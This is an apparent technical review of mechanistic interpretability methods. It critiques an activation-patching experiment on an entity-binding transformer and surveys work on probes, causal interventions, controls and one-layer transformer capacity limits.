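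Small score differences disrupt the tie much more easily than the flip. If the two scores differ by only 0.1, the weights are 0.525 and 0.475, but $D$ is 1.2, which means odds of more than three to one. The keys will rarely be that close, because the two commas differ in their positions and contents. The model probably gives one value clearly higher odds on many prompts, which an average $D$ near zero would conceal. A histogram of $D$ would show whether it is near zero on each prompt or only on average.

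### What the flip rules out

The result shows that the second layer does not copy e52 directly from its own position, a possibility the attention scores had left open. The team changed only the commas, so any route that bypassed the addresses there would still have favoured e52 and kept $D$ below 24.5.

The address also does not appear to carry the answer itself. If it contained a trace of e52, moving it to the distractor's comma would favour e52, not e75. Suppose this trace adds $H$ to the logit of the value that originally went with the address. The logit difference would then be $-(G+H)$ before the intervention and $G-H$ after it, which sum to $-2H$. The reported figures sum to 0.03, so $H$ is practically zero. This is better evidence than the probe, whose accuracy of 0.0 per cent is puzzling, but only if the team copied the address from the target's own comma. They call the address "target-style",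 which could also describe an average over many prompts, and an average would contain no trace of any one value.

After the patch, only the content head's output at the distractor's comma still depends on e75. Since the model now outputs e75, the value must reach the second layer through that head. The experiment did not intervene on the content head, so this conclusion is an inference by elimination.

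### What it leaves open

The patched address feeds the second layer's values as well as its keys. The derivation assumes that only the keys matter, and the near-perfect symmetry fits that assumption, but changes that affect both logits equally cancel in the difference between them. The team also did not patch the queries, so the experiment shows what identifies a fact but not which first-layer head passes the subject of the question to the second layer.

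The write-up reports no run that only corrupts the original address, and no run with a random vector in place of the relocated one. Corruption alone would produce at least half of the total change of 49 in $D$, and perhaps make $D$ positive. If the target's comma loses all its attention and the distractors share it equally, each gets about 19 per cent on average in prompts of five to eight facts, and $D$ rises to about +5. If the corrupted comma keeps an equal share, $D$ rises to zero. The evidence for relocation is that $D$ reached 24.5 rather than about 5.

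### The missing tests

The circuit makes a definite prediction for each of the following tests on the example prompt:

| Test | Change | Predicted answer | Predicted $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key-only path patch | relocate one address and corrupt the other, for the second layer's keys only | e75 | +24.5 |
| Value-only path patch | the same changes, for the values only | e52 | −24.5 |
| Query swap | at the question mark, insert the address head's result from a run that asks r1 e40 ? | e75 | +24.5 |
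| Content swap | exchange the content head's results at the two commas | e75 | +24.5 |
| Unrelated donor | give the distractor the address of a fact that matches neither e17 nor r3 | e52 | −24.5 |
| Corruption only | corrupt the target's address | no consistent answer | 0 to +5 |

A failed query swap would be especially informative, because it would suggest that the second layer takes the queried entity from the content head, so that the patched query combines e17 with r1. No fact matches both parts, but e17 r3, e17 r9 and e40 r1 each match one, so the model would split its probability among e52, e24 and e75.

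*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this kind on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes both images and text. Each image is a strip of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and the model has to name the letter inside a given shape. The shape serves as the address and the letter as the content. The researchers paired runs with different images and questions so that each kind of information a patch might move would lead the model to answer with a different letter.

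They first patched heads at the token that names the shape. When the queries of eight heads came from the other run, the model answered the other run's question using its own image in 81.0 per cent of cases. When the keys came from the other run, it selected the panel where the shape named in its own question appeared in the other image (83.1 per cent). When both came from the other run, it selected the same panel as that run and read the letter there from its own image (95.0 per cent). Patching the values left the answer unchanged in 95.4 per cent of cases, because the heads at this stage pick up only a location and the model reads the letter later.

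The same design would suit the entity-binding model. A donor prompt could contain e17 r3 in a different position, with different values and a different question. Patching the query should then produce the receiving prompt's answer to the donor's question. Patching all the addresses should produce the receiving prompt's value at the position where the donor has e17 r3. Patching the contents should produce the donor's value at the comma of the original answer. If these three values differ, the answer alone is enough to identify what the patch moved.

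### Unnatural activations

An intervention can disrupt a model in ways unrelated to the information it removes. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared corrupting a prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of key tokens with corrupting it by replacing those tokens with similar ones. They tested both methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary".

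A few late heads, the name movers, attend to the right name and copy it. On clean prompts, their average attention weight on that name was 0.58. When the researchers replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the two names swapped roles and the heads attended to "John" in the same way. When the researchers added noise instead, the heads split their attention between the names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. The researchers then restored the values of the earlier heads that largely control the name movers. This recovered the full logit difference after token replacement (1.04 on a scale where 1 is complete recovery), but only half after noise (0.49).

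Zhang and Nanda call this tentative evidence that noise disrupts the mechanism itself. The choice of corruption also changed where a much larger model, GPT-2 XL, seemed to recall facts. With noise, patching showed a clear peak in the middle layers, two to five times as high as with token replacement. Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement whenever possible. Ablation raises a similar concern, so *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) prefers activations from real inputs to zeros or averages.

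The relocation experiment avoids the worst of this problem because the copied address is a vector that the model produces itself. The combination of activations may still be new to the model, since relocation alone leaves two commas with the same address and different contents. If prompts could contain such contradictory facts, the model would probably have given the wrong one of two possible answers to about 20 of the 8,000 test questions. The perfect score suggests that the team excluded such prompts, in which case the model never learned what to do with a tie. Exchanging the two addresses would be cleaner than corrupting one of them, because the activations would then match those for a real prompt in which e52 and e75 have changed places, apart from traces of position.

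### Metrics and the choice of prompts

Both guides to activation patching recommend the logit difference over probability. Zhang and Nanda show that probability can miss a component that makes the answer worse. After token replacement, the probability of the original answer was only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Patching one head known to hurt performance lowered it by 0.022, which was below their detection threshold, but the logit difference revealed the head.

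But the logit difference can also mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that it rises both when the desired answer's logit goes up and when its competitor's goes down. A patch that only damages the model tends to shrink the lead of whichever answer ranked first, which looks like partial success. For example, corruption alone could raise $D$ by nearly 30 without the model ranking the chosen distractor above the others. Counting top answers would reveal this, because the distractor's value should rank first in about one prompt in five after corruption alone, but in nearly all prompts after corruption and relocation together.

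Counting correct answers has the opposite weakness, because it misses changes too small to alter the answer. If the two second-layer heads contribute equally, removing one should reduce the margin in favour of the right answer from 24.5 to about 12 but leave accuracy at 100 per cent. We might conclude from accuracy alone that the head does nothing. In larger models, other heads may also compensate for a missing one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which this compensation restored about 70 per cent of the lost effect.

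Patching can reveal only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Zhang and Nanda found at most one of the three name movers when they changed the second mention of the repeated name, but they found all three with nearly every method when they changed the other two names instead. Likewise, if we change only the question in the lookup task, the fact addresses stay the same and patching them has no effect, even though the model cannot answer without them.

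### Patches that open unused routes

The relocation experiment replaced a head's whole result. Many studies instead patch a single direction, often one that they have trained to change the output as much as possible. Makelov and colleagues describe a danger of this method in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). Suppose that one direction, $v_{\text{disc}}$, varies between inputs but is disconnected from the output, so that $W_{\text{out}} v_{\text{disc}} = 0$. Another direction, $v_{\text{dorm}}$, could affect the output but is dormant, meaning that it hardly varies. Now patch along their normalised sum,

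$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,(v_{\text{disc}} + v_{\text{dorm}}).$$

The patch replaces the activation's projection on $v$, $p_A$, with the projection from another input, $p_B$. These differ because of the disconnected part, but the patch moves the activation along both directions. The output therefore changes by

$$\frac{p_B - p_A}{\sqrt2}\; W_{\text{out}}\, v_{\text{dorm}}.$$

Patching along either direction alone would have done almost nothing. The combined patch changes the behaviour through a route the network does not normally use, and a researcher could mistake that route for the mechanism.

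Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute the interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under the technical definition. They attribute the cases observed in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the patches, but agree that the examples have helped the field.

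Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare learned patches with copying the whole activation, which involves no training. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output the opposite way. In one small language model that read film reviews, a direction trained in the usual way moved the output three times as far as copying the whole activation did. The usual training objective rewards ever larger effects. When they instead trained the direction to match the effect of the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared, which supports Wu and colleagues on the role of training. However, directions trained in the usual way also had effects at sites where copying the whole activation had no significant effect, which is close to what Makelov and colleagues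 feared.

The reference does not apply directly to relocation, because copying everything at the target's comma onto the distractor's comma would also copy the content e52, and the model would still answer e52. Copying only the address has a larger effect on $D$ than copying everything, because the copied content would push the answer back toward e52. We expect this from the circuit, since the experiment aims to separate address from content.

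The first-order approximation would also fail for parts of the address. If we relocate only the e17 part or only the r3 part and leave the original address intact, the distractor becomes a half match. Under the earlier estimate, it then gets about 1/380 of the target's attention, and $D$ changes by only about 0.1. Relocating both parts changes $D$ by 24.5. A test of the separate parts should therefore measure the second layer's scores before the softmax, where their effects add up.

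### A route that suffices but is not needed

A patch can also restore an answer through a natural route that the model rarely uses. Bruijns and colleagues found an example in small two-layer transformers with MLPs. Each prompt contains four labeled strings and a fifth unlabeled one. In each prompt, the label is either always the first symbol of the string or always the last, so the model must infer the rule from the examples. In one training schedule, most prompts used the last-symbol rule at first, and the two rules became equally common later.

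When the researchers replaced the second attention layer's output with its average, these models still solved the last-symbol task with 99.1 per cent accuracy, but accuracy on the first-symbol task fell to 2.06 per cent. They then relabelled the examples in last-symbol prompts by the other rule, so that the model gave the other answer. Restoring the second attention layer's clean keys and values together recovered all of the original performance, while the keys alone recovered 39 per cent and the values alone 19 per cent. So that layer can solve the last-symbol task, but the model doesn't need it, although this restoration result alone would have suggested that it does. Bruijns and colleagues explain that the first layer already writes the answer where the second layer's MLP can read it, and restoring the MLP's input recovered 89 per cent of the original performance.

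Gandikota and colleagues avoided this mistake by testing their proposed route in both directions. They had found 16 heads that seem to carry the selected location from the token that names the shape to the answer position. When they let only these heads read a patched location in an otherwise unmodified run, the answer changed as predicted in 89.0 per cent of cases. When they kept the patch but gave these heads the original values, the original answer returned in 99.8 per cent of cases, so the patched location affected the output almost entirely through these heads.

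### Controls

A patch always changes something, so measuring its effect requires baselines besides the unmodified model. Wessel (2026) used several in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*. The task is to continue patterns of the form ABA or ABB with arbitrary words. In the proposed circuit, one group of heads turns words into abstract variables, another continues their pattern, and a third retrieves the right word. Wessel copied the heads' results, the same kind of activation as in the relocation experiment, from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one.

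In the language model Gemma 2-2B, this raised accuracy on ABA patterns from 16.5 to 87.5 per cent, whereas patching the same number of random heads from outside the circuit lowered it to 9.0 per cent. In Llama 3.1-8B, patching all the circuit's heads together raised accuracy from 59.5 to 94.5 per cent. Patching random heads also raised it, to 66.5 per cent, so a gain of a few points in that model would not be evidence about the circuit.

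To find out what information the patches carried, Wessel also used donor prompts with the same rule but entirely different words. In Gemma, patching only the heads that continue the pattern gave 70.5 per cent accuracy with matching words and 54.0 per cent with different ones. About 70 per cent of the gain therefore came from information that does not depend on the words. In Llama, accuracy was 83.0 per cent with both kinds of donor prompt.

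A third control tested whether any large disturbance would raise accuracy. In Gemma, adding a vector extracted from the circuit's heads to prompts without examples raised accuracy on ABA patterns from 1 to 86 per cent. Adding random vectors of the same length reduced accuracy to zero.

Similar controls would work for the entity-binding model. The address could come from another prompt that contains e17 r3 with a different value and different neighbours. If the address encodes only the entity and the relation, this donor should work as well as the target's own comma. A random vector of the same length should not attract the second layer's attention. The only other first-layer head is the content head, so instead of patching random heads, the control would copy the content head's result from the target's comma to the distractor's. The answer should stay e52, and the second layer's attention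 should barely change.

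## Cases where a readable variable is not the one the model uses

In the entity-binding model, probes can read the entity and the relation from the address, and the relocation experiment shows that the second layer uses the address. But a model does not always use a variable that probes can read. Two studies from 2026 trained small transformers on tasks with known solutions and found quantities from those solutions in the activations. Interventions showed that the models' answers hardly depended on some of these quantities, at least at the points tested. The models in both studies contain MLPs, which can compute new quantities at every position, so they have more ways than an attention-only model to hold information that no later component uses.

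### Removing what a probe has found

The direct way to test whether a model uses a decoded variable is to delete the variable and see whether the model's predictions change. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, developed this test on the language model BERT. They trained a linear probe on BERT's activations and removed the directions it relied on. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the probe's weight vectors, the new activation is

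$$h' = h - U U^T h.$$

A second probe may still find the variable in the remaining directions, so they repeated the procedure until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. BERT then predicted words from the altered activations.

Probe accuracy was a poor guide to how much word prediction depended on a property. A probe identified whether a word begins a phrase with 85.1 per cent accuracy, against 59.3 per cent for always giving the more common answer, but removing this information from the last layer barely changed word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0 to 94.2 per cent. A probe for coarse parts of speech had 92.3 per cent accuracy, and removing that information lowered word-prediction accuracy from 94.1 to 61.9 per cent. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7 per cent. Across six properties, the rank correlation between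 probe accuracy and importance was 0.085, although six points are too few to establish much either way.

Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them in the last one. When BERT had to predict hidden words, removing information about where phrases start did the most damage at layers 5 and 7. A removal that does no damage is therefore evidence only about the part of the network after it.

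The comparison with random directions is essential because deleting any directions can do damage. To remove grammatical dependency labels, the original procedure deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment and found that random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of three properties, so those results give no evidence that the model uses those properties. Mean projection gave a clearer result. It removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's average activation and the average of the rest. Removing 41 directions for dependency labels lowered word prediction accuracy from 94.1 to 79.5 per cent, while removing 41 random directions lowered it by 0.1 points.

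### Bracket matching

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, applied this kind of test to transformers with two layers and one head per layer. The models learned to continue balanced bracket sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent unclosed bracket and produce a closing bracket of the same type. Like the lookup task, this requires retrieval, but the model finds the right position from the nesting rather than from a description in a query. The basic models scored between 98.2 and 100 per cent on the main measure, long-distance accuracy, which covers pairs of brackets at least ten positions apart.

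The team probed for the type of the matching bracket, the nesting depth (1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in the sequence `([{}])`) and the distance between two tokens in the tree that describes the nesting. The probe for bracket type was perfectly accurate. The depth probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the true values, and the distance probe's only 0.35. The distance probe's squared error was larger than that of always predicting the mean, so distance was weakly decodable at best. Depth was easier to decode in four other models the team trained on harder versions of the task.

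Removing the depth directions from the residual stream did not lower long-distance accuracy in the harder versions. Removing the two main distance directions did not lower it in the basic model either, and removing eight lowered it by only 0.015. Removing random subspaces with two and eight dimensions lowered it by 0.197 and 0.485. The random subspaces probably did more damage because they overlapped with the directions that represent the bracket type, which have little spare room in a stream of width 64.

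The second layer's attention had a much larger effect. At a closing bracket, the head gives at least 98 per cent of its attention to the matching bracket. When the team blocked this connection in the harder versions, long-distance accuracy fell by 0.967 on average, compared with 0.014 for a random connection. Blocking a random connection should have little effect, because all the other positions share the last 2 per cent. The size of the drop is more informative. The models kept between 2.2 and 4.6 per cent accuracy, about what they would get by guessing among the 20 to 40 bracket types in these tasks, so they had lost the information that the head was supposed to fetch.

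Activation patching gave the same location. The team changed the type of an opening bracket so that the model closed it wrongly, then restored activations from the original run at the closing position. Restoring them before the second layer's attention recovered essentially nothing, and restoring them after it recovered everything. Sharma and colleagues point out that the full recovery was unavoidable, because no later step moves information between positions. Only the failed restoration is evidence about the location, since it shows that the bracket type had not reached the closing position before the second layer's attention.

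### How the removed directions can still matter

In another experiment, the team removed the probed directions from the second-layer head's queries and keys instead of from the residual stream. They mapped the directions through $W_Q$ and $W_K$ and deleted the resulting components before computing the attention weights. Removing 8 dimensions reduced attention on the matching bracket by 0.778, and removing 32 reduced it by 0.890. The team concluded that the directions take part in routing after all.

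Both results can hold if the interventions act at different points in the computation. The team fitted the probes to states from the final block and compared them with random subspaces in the same layer. If they also removed the directions there, they did so after the second-layer head had fetched the bracket type, so the removal could show only that the last step, turning the type into a prediction, does not need depth or distance. The query and key experiment acts earlier, before the head has chosen where to attend.

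The two operations also remove different information. Suppose the residual stream consists of two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, the query is their sum, and a probe reads only $h_1$. Deleting $h_1$ from the stream leaves a query of $h_2$. Deleting the direction in query space onto which $h_1$ maps leaves nothing, because $h_2$ maps onto the same direction. Large damage in query space therefore shows that the head depends on the components the probed directions feed into, but those components may also carry other information. The appendix gives no comparison with random directions in query and key space, which would help to separate these possibilities.

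Two more details weaken the claim that the model does not use depth. Removing the direction from which a probe reads the bracket type also had a much smaller effect than blocking attention, even though the model must use the type to answer correctly. Twenty types can take up to 19 dimensions, so the removal probably left much of the information in place, and a weak effect does not by itself show that a variable is unused. Long-distance accuracy may also be a poor test of whether the model uses depth, because it depends on choosing the right type of closing bracket, while depth determines whether a sequence can end and whether the next bracket must close.

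Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, reports the opposite result for counter languages, where the valid continuations depend on running counts. Removing the main direction of a depth probe reduced accuracy to nearly zero. Depth can therefore be essential for one task but unnecessary for one measure of success on another.

### A quotient that the output does not read

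Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, provide stronger evidence, because they tested what a particular route carries. Their transformers have ten layers with 12 heads each and find one digit of a number in another base. The prompt gives a number $N$ up to 999, a base $B$ from 2 to 30 and a digit position $D$, counted from the right and starting at 0. The answer is

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

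For $N = 100$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, the quotient is 6.25 and the answer is 6. Three training runs averaged 99.83 per cent accuracy on combinations of numbers and bases that were not in the training data.

The formula suggests that a model might compute the power $B^D$, divide, round down and take the remainder. Linear regression probes made this plausible. At the token that gives the digit position, they predicted the power with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 1.00 and the quotient with an $R^2$ of 0.96. They predicted the final answer best at the output positions, near the last layer.

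Much of this was already present before training. A regression on the raw values of $N$, $B$ and $D$ explained only half the variance in the quotient, so the trained network makes the quotient easier to read. But networks with random initial weights did too, in some cases almost as well as the trained ones. At the layer where training helped most with the quotient, it closed only a third of the gap between the untrained network's $R^2$ and a perfect score. The untrained networks probably did this well because their random MLPs compute many nonlinear functions of their input, which a regression can combine into an approximate quotient.

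Darade and Thorat then tested what information the output positions take from the digit-position token. When they blocked attention to this token in the last eight layers, accuracy stayed at 91.0 per cent, but also blocking it in the second layer reduced accuracy to 35.1 per cent. The model therefore relies on information taken from the token in an early layer. This result alone does not show what that information is, because probes can find the quotient in the early layers too.

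To find out, they patched the route. While the model processed one prompt, the source, its output positions received the digit-position token's keys and values from another prompt, the donor, at every layer. The donor differed from the source in only one of the three inputs. For a source with $N = 100$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, we can work out the answer that each hypothesis predicts if the model takes everything else from the source:

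| Change in the donor | If the route carries $N/B^D$ | If it carries $B^D$ | If it carries only $D$ | Result over all tested prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $N = 255$ | 15 | 6 | 6 | source's answer in 100% |
| $B = 10$ | 10 | 10 | 6 | source's answer in 100% |
| $D = 0$ | 4 | 4 | 4 | donor's answer in 99.84% |

The hypothesis that the route carries only $D$ is the only one that fits all three rows. The quotient and the power are readable at the token, but the output positions do not take them from there. Patching only the second layer transferred the donor's answer in 67.6 per cent of cases, so the model reads the digit position over several layers.

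Darade and Thorat leave open the possibility that the model computes a quotient at the output positions, which they did not analyse. They also searched for a small set of attention connections sufficient for the task. With a fifth of the candidate connections, the model reached 93.4 per cent accuracy, and in this reduced network the number, the base and the digit position reach the output by mostly separate routes. The quotient at the digit-position token may be a by-product. A transformer applies the same MLP weights at every position, so weights that help the output positions combine their inputs may produce a similar quantity elsewhere, where no later component uses it.

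Some models do use the intermediate variables that probes can read. According to the abstract of *Identifying latent algorithms in Transformers via RASP*, probes found the intermediate results of several RASP programs in transformers trained on the same tasks, and interventions showed that the probed subspaces were crucial for accuracy.

A probe can also combine information the model uses with information it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe on the language model Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They ranked SAE features by alignment with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13 per cent of answers, and removing 54 changed 27 per cent. Removing 16 that ranked high only on probe alignment changed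 6 per cent, and removing 16 random features changed 1 per cent. The gap is partly due to the selection method, because the sensitivity ranking is meant to predict the effect of an intervention. On held-out statements, the gap between features high on both lists and those high only on probe alignment was smaller (12.2 against 8.5 per cent).

### Redundancy and compensation

Removing a variable found by a probe can fail to change the model's output because the model stores the same information twice. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a vector made of two identical copies of a variable. If the model uses the first copy and the probe has learned to use the second, changing the second copy does not change the output.

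They found such duplication in BERT models. In one model fine-tuned for question answering, one half of the activation vector contained 2.7 nats of information about a word's depth in the syntax tree and the other half contained 2.8, but the whole vector also contained only 2.8. They then trained probes while hiding random parts of each probe's input, which pushes the probe to use every copy of the information. When they edited activations with these probes, they found that some models used syntax where standard probes had shown no effect.

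Repeated removal, as in amnesic probing, deals with copies of a variable in the same vector but not with copies at other positions. Later layers may also recompute the variable. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy.

Later components can also offset the removal of an earlier one. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that knocking out one attention layer in a language model increased the effect of another. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such components are always active rather than switching on in response to damage. For example, one component might raise the right answer's logit by 10 while a later one always subtracts 40 per cent of that signal. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit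 falls by 6 rather than 10.

To test this, they varied the signal in steps instead of deleting it. They wrote a later component's contribution as $E(\lambda) = c + \gamma\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal no longer distinguishes true from false statements, and −1 when it is reversed. In four language models, 68 of 81 later directions had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 opposed the signal, with negative slopes. Straight lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the response at intermediate values fairly well. A component that switched on only after damage would not have followed such a line.

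Removing depth has only a weak effect, but redundancy and compensation can hide the effect of a variable the model uses. They cannot easily explain why a patch makes the model give a specific different answer, as it did in 99.84 per cent of cases, so the patching result supports a firmer conclusion.

### Testing the address in the same way

An attention-only model has less scope for by-products like the quotient, because its first-layer heads only average vectors that each describe one token. A copied token can still go unused, however, and the evidence differs between the parts of the circuit:

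| Claim | Probe accuracy | Removal of the decoded part | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The address at the comma identifies the fact | 100% | not reported | changes the answer as predicted |
| The second layer's query comes from the address head | 100% | not reported | not reported |
| The value comes from the content head | 100% | not reported | indirect support from moving the address |

The relocation experiment provides evidence that the model uses the address at the comma, which was lacking for the quotient. Moving the address makes the model return another fact's value, much as patching the digit position makes the other model return another digit. The model is also unlikely to rely on a second copy of the original address at another position, because the flip would then have been incomplete.

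The only evidence about the query side comes from probes, as was true of the quotient before the patching experiments. The content head could therefore still be a source of the queried entity.

The relocation experiment also moved the head's whole result, so it does not show that the entity and relation parts both matter. In prompts where no other fact shares the queried entity, probably the great majority, the entity part alone could make the relocated address the best match. The model's perfect accuracy suggests that it uses the relation, but not that it reads the relation from the address.

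Amnesic probing could test the two parts separately, although deleting directions would be too crude. The entities can take up 99 of the head's dimensions, of which there are probably 128, so removing them might destroy much of the relation as well. The additive fit allows a more exact removal. One can subtract the fitted entity part $f_E$ or relation part $g_R$ from the address at every comma and leave the other part intact. If the address works as claimed and the team drew the facts uniformly, we can predict the accuracy:

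| Part subtracted | What the second layer can still match | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| relation | entity | 97% |
| entity | relation | 76% |
| both | neither | 16% |

A loss of three points in the first row would only reflect how rarely the test prompts require the relation, so it would not be evidence that the model hardly uses it. On prompts with exactly one other fact about the queried entity, the same removal should reduce accuracy to about 50 per cent.

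## Ruling out simpler explanations and testing the whole account

More than one procedure could give a perfect score. Moving an address changed the entity-binding model's answer, but that experiment did not test whether the model checks both the entity and the relation. To find out which procedure the model uses, we need prompts on which the procedures give different answers.

### Rules that could also score 100 per cent

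If no distractor shares the queried entity, a model can ignore the relation and still answer every question. Half-matching distractors, such as e17 r9 e24 when the question is r3 e17 ?, would show whether a model does this. *Investigating Relational Composition* does not report separate results for such prompts or break down its accuracy by type of distractor. The abstract of *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* does not mention such a test either.

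The test set may already contain prompts in which a distractor shares the queried entity or relation. If the team drew facts uniformly, about 430 of the 8,000 test prompts have a distractor with the queried entity, and about 3,500 have one with the queried relation. A model that used only the entity would then get about 215 questions wrong, and one that used only the relation would get about 1,900 wrong, so the perfect score would rule out both rules. But if the sampling never repeated an entity within a prompt, the score is no evidence against matching on the entity alone.

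Half-matching prompts would also show how much each part of the address contributes. The correct fact's margin over a distractor with the same entity equals the relation term, and its margin over one with the same relation equals the entity term. If the model ignored the relation, the margin over the same-entity distractor would be about zero.

A model could answer without any matching if the queried fact always came at the same place in the prompt. Shuffling the facts tests this, because the right answer stays the same while its place changes. The number of facts should also vary, because in a prompt with five facts, the third from the start is also the third from the end, and shuffling alone can't separate these two rules. Prompts with more than eight facts are less suitable, since a failure there might only mean that the model never trained on those positions. The write-up reports neither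 test, but the relocation experiment counts against a purely positional rule, because the answer changed while every fact stayed in place.

The model could also be answering from memory. If each pair had the same value in every training prompt, such as e52 for e17 r3, the model could learn the 1,000 answers and ignore the facts in the prompt. Giving a familiar pair a new value would reveal this, because the model would still answer with the old one.

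One small family of prompts can test all these rules together. It starts from

`e17 r3 e52 , e17 r9 e61 , e08 r3 e61 , e08 r9 e52 , e33 r7 e90 , r3 e17 ?`

and varies it by five independent choices:

- whether the question names e17 or e08
- whether the question names r3 or r9
- whether e17 and e08 trade places in the facts
- whether r3 and r9 trade places in the facts
- whether e52 and e61 trade places in the facts

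This gives 32 prompts. Each choice on its own switches the right answer between e52 and e61, so a rule that ignores any one of them can be right in at most half the cases:

| Rule | When it would score 100% on the reported test | Best score on the 32 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Match the entity only | no distractor shares the queried entity | 16 |
| Match the relation only | no distractor shares the queried relation | 16 |
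| Return the value at a fixed place | the queried fact is always at that place | 16 |
| Recall the answer from training | each pair always has the same value | 16 |
| Match both parts in the prompt | always | 32 |

If the team's sampling excluded repeated entities or values, the model never trained on such prompts, so a failure would be harder to interpret. A score of 32 would be convincing either way.

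### What one layer can and cannot do

The two-stage account would also be in doubt if a single layer could do the lookup. The usual reason for thinking it cannot is that the query at the last position does not yet contain the address. *attention is a learned pointer dereference* (2026), a blog post about a related task, gives this reason and calls the obstacle structural rather than a matter of capacity.

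Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove that a one-layer transformer must have a size at least proportional to $n$ to solve the induction task on sequences of length $n$. They measure size by the product $hmp$ of the number of heads $h$, the width $m$ and the numerical precision in bits $p$. With two layers, a constant number of heads, constant width and about $\log n$ bits of precision are enough.

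The proof uses a communication game. Alice has $k$ bits $f_1, \dots, f_k$ and Bob has a number $i^*$. Alice sends one message, after which Bob must name the bit $f_{i^*}$. Since Alice does not know which bit Bob needs, her message must contain at least $k$ bits. Now suppose that a one-layer transformer solves the induction task, and give it the sequence

$$e_1, f_1, e_2, f_2, \dots, e_k, f_k, \text{?}$$

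where Bob sets $e_{i^*}$ to a question mark and every other $e_i$ to 0. The token that followed the earlier question mark is $f_{i^*}$, so the transformer's output is the bit that Bob needs.

Both players know the last token, and therefore the query. Each head's output is a weighted sum of values divided by the sum of the weights, and both sums split into a part that Alice can compute and a part that Bob can compute. For each head, Alice sends the weighted average of her own values, which takes $m$ numbers, and the logarithm of her total weight. Bob adds his part and finishes the computation. The message contains at most $C\,hmp$ bits for some constant $C$, and it must contain at least $k$, so

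$$hmp \ge \frac{k}{C} = \frac{n-1}{2C}.$$

*Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup* (Hampe, Strobl and colleagues, 2026) adapts this proof to a task closer to the entity-binding problem. The prompt lists key-value pairs and ends with one of the keys, and the model must return its value. If keys and values occupy consecutive positions and the vocabulary has $N$ tokens, a one-layer model needs a size of at least $\tfrac13 N \log_2 N$.

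For 100 tokens, the bound is about 221. A single layer with two heads, a width of 256 and 16-bit numbers has a size of 8,192, so the bound does not exclude a one-layer solution at the scale of the entity-binding model. Hampe and colleagues also show that a large enough layer succeeds. In their construction, one head of width $2N+2$ copies a description of the entire prompt into a single vector. It gives each token an attention weight proportional to the token's number in the vocabulary and records that weight in a coordinate reserved for the token's position. MLPs then compute the answer. The obstacle to a one-layer solution is therefore limited capacity, at least in a model with MLPs.

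The task is much easier when each key shares a position with its value. One layer with one head, a width of 4 and about $\log N$ bits of precision is then enough. The construction represents each token as a point on a circle, so the dot product of two tokens is 1 if they match and less if they do not. With 1,000 tokens, the closest mismatch scores only 0.00001 below the match, so an ordinary softmax gives the two almost equal weight. The proof avoids this by giving all the weight to the highest score. Representing each token on two circles, with well-chosen frequencies, widens the gap to 0.0077.

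Training results showed the same division. On dictionaries of 100 pairs from a vocabulary of 1,000, one-layer models of width 16 and 32 exceeded 99 per cent accuracy when key and value shared a position. Models of width 4 stayed near chance, although a solution of that width exists. When keys and values were in consecutive positions, accuracy was about 0.5 per cent, below the 1 per cent expected from picking a dictionary value at random. Even on dictionaries of ten pairs from a vocabulary of 20, accuracy reached only 21.7 per cent.

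The first layer of the entity-binding model turns the difficult version of the task into the easy one by bringing each address and its content together at a comma. Hampe and colleagues prove that two layers of width 7 can do the same for a dictionary by copying each key next to its value. Their construction includes feed-forward layers, but *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each can perform induction without them.

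### A stricter limit without MLPs

An attention-only model cannot use the large one-layer solution, because that solution does its main computation in the feed-forward layers. The family of 32 prompts gives a much stronger limit for such models, one that holds at any width and precision.

In a one-layer attention-only model, each head gives every token a weight that depends only on that token and its position, since the query at the question mark never changes. Let $D$ be the logit of e52 minus the logit of e61. With $h$ heads,

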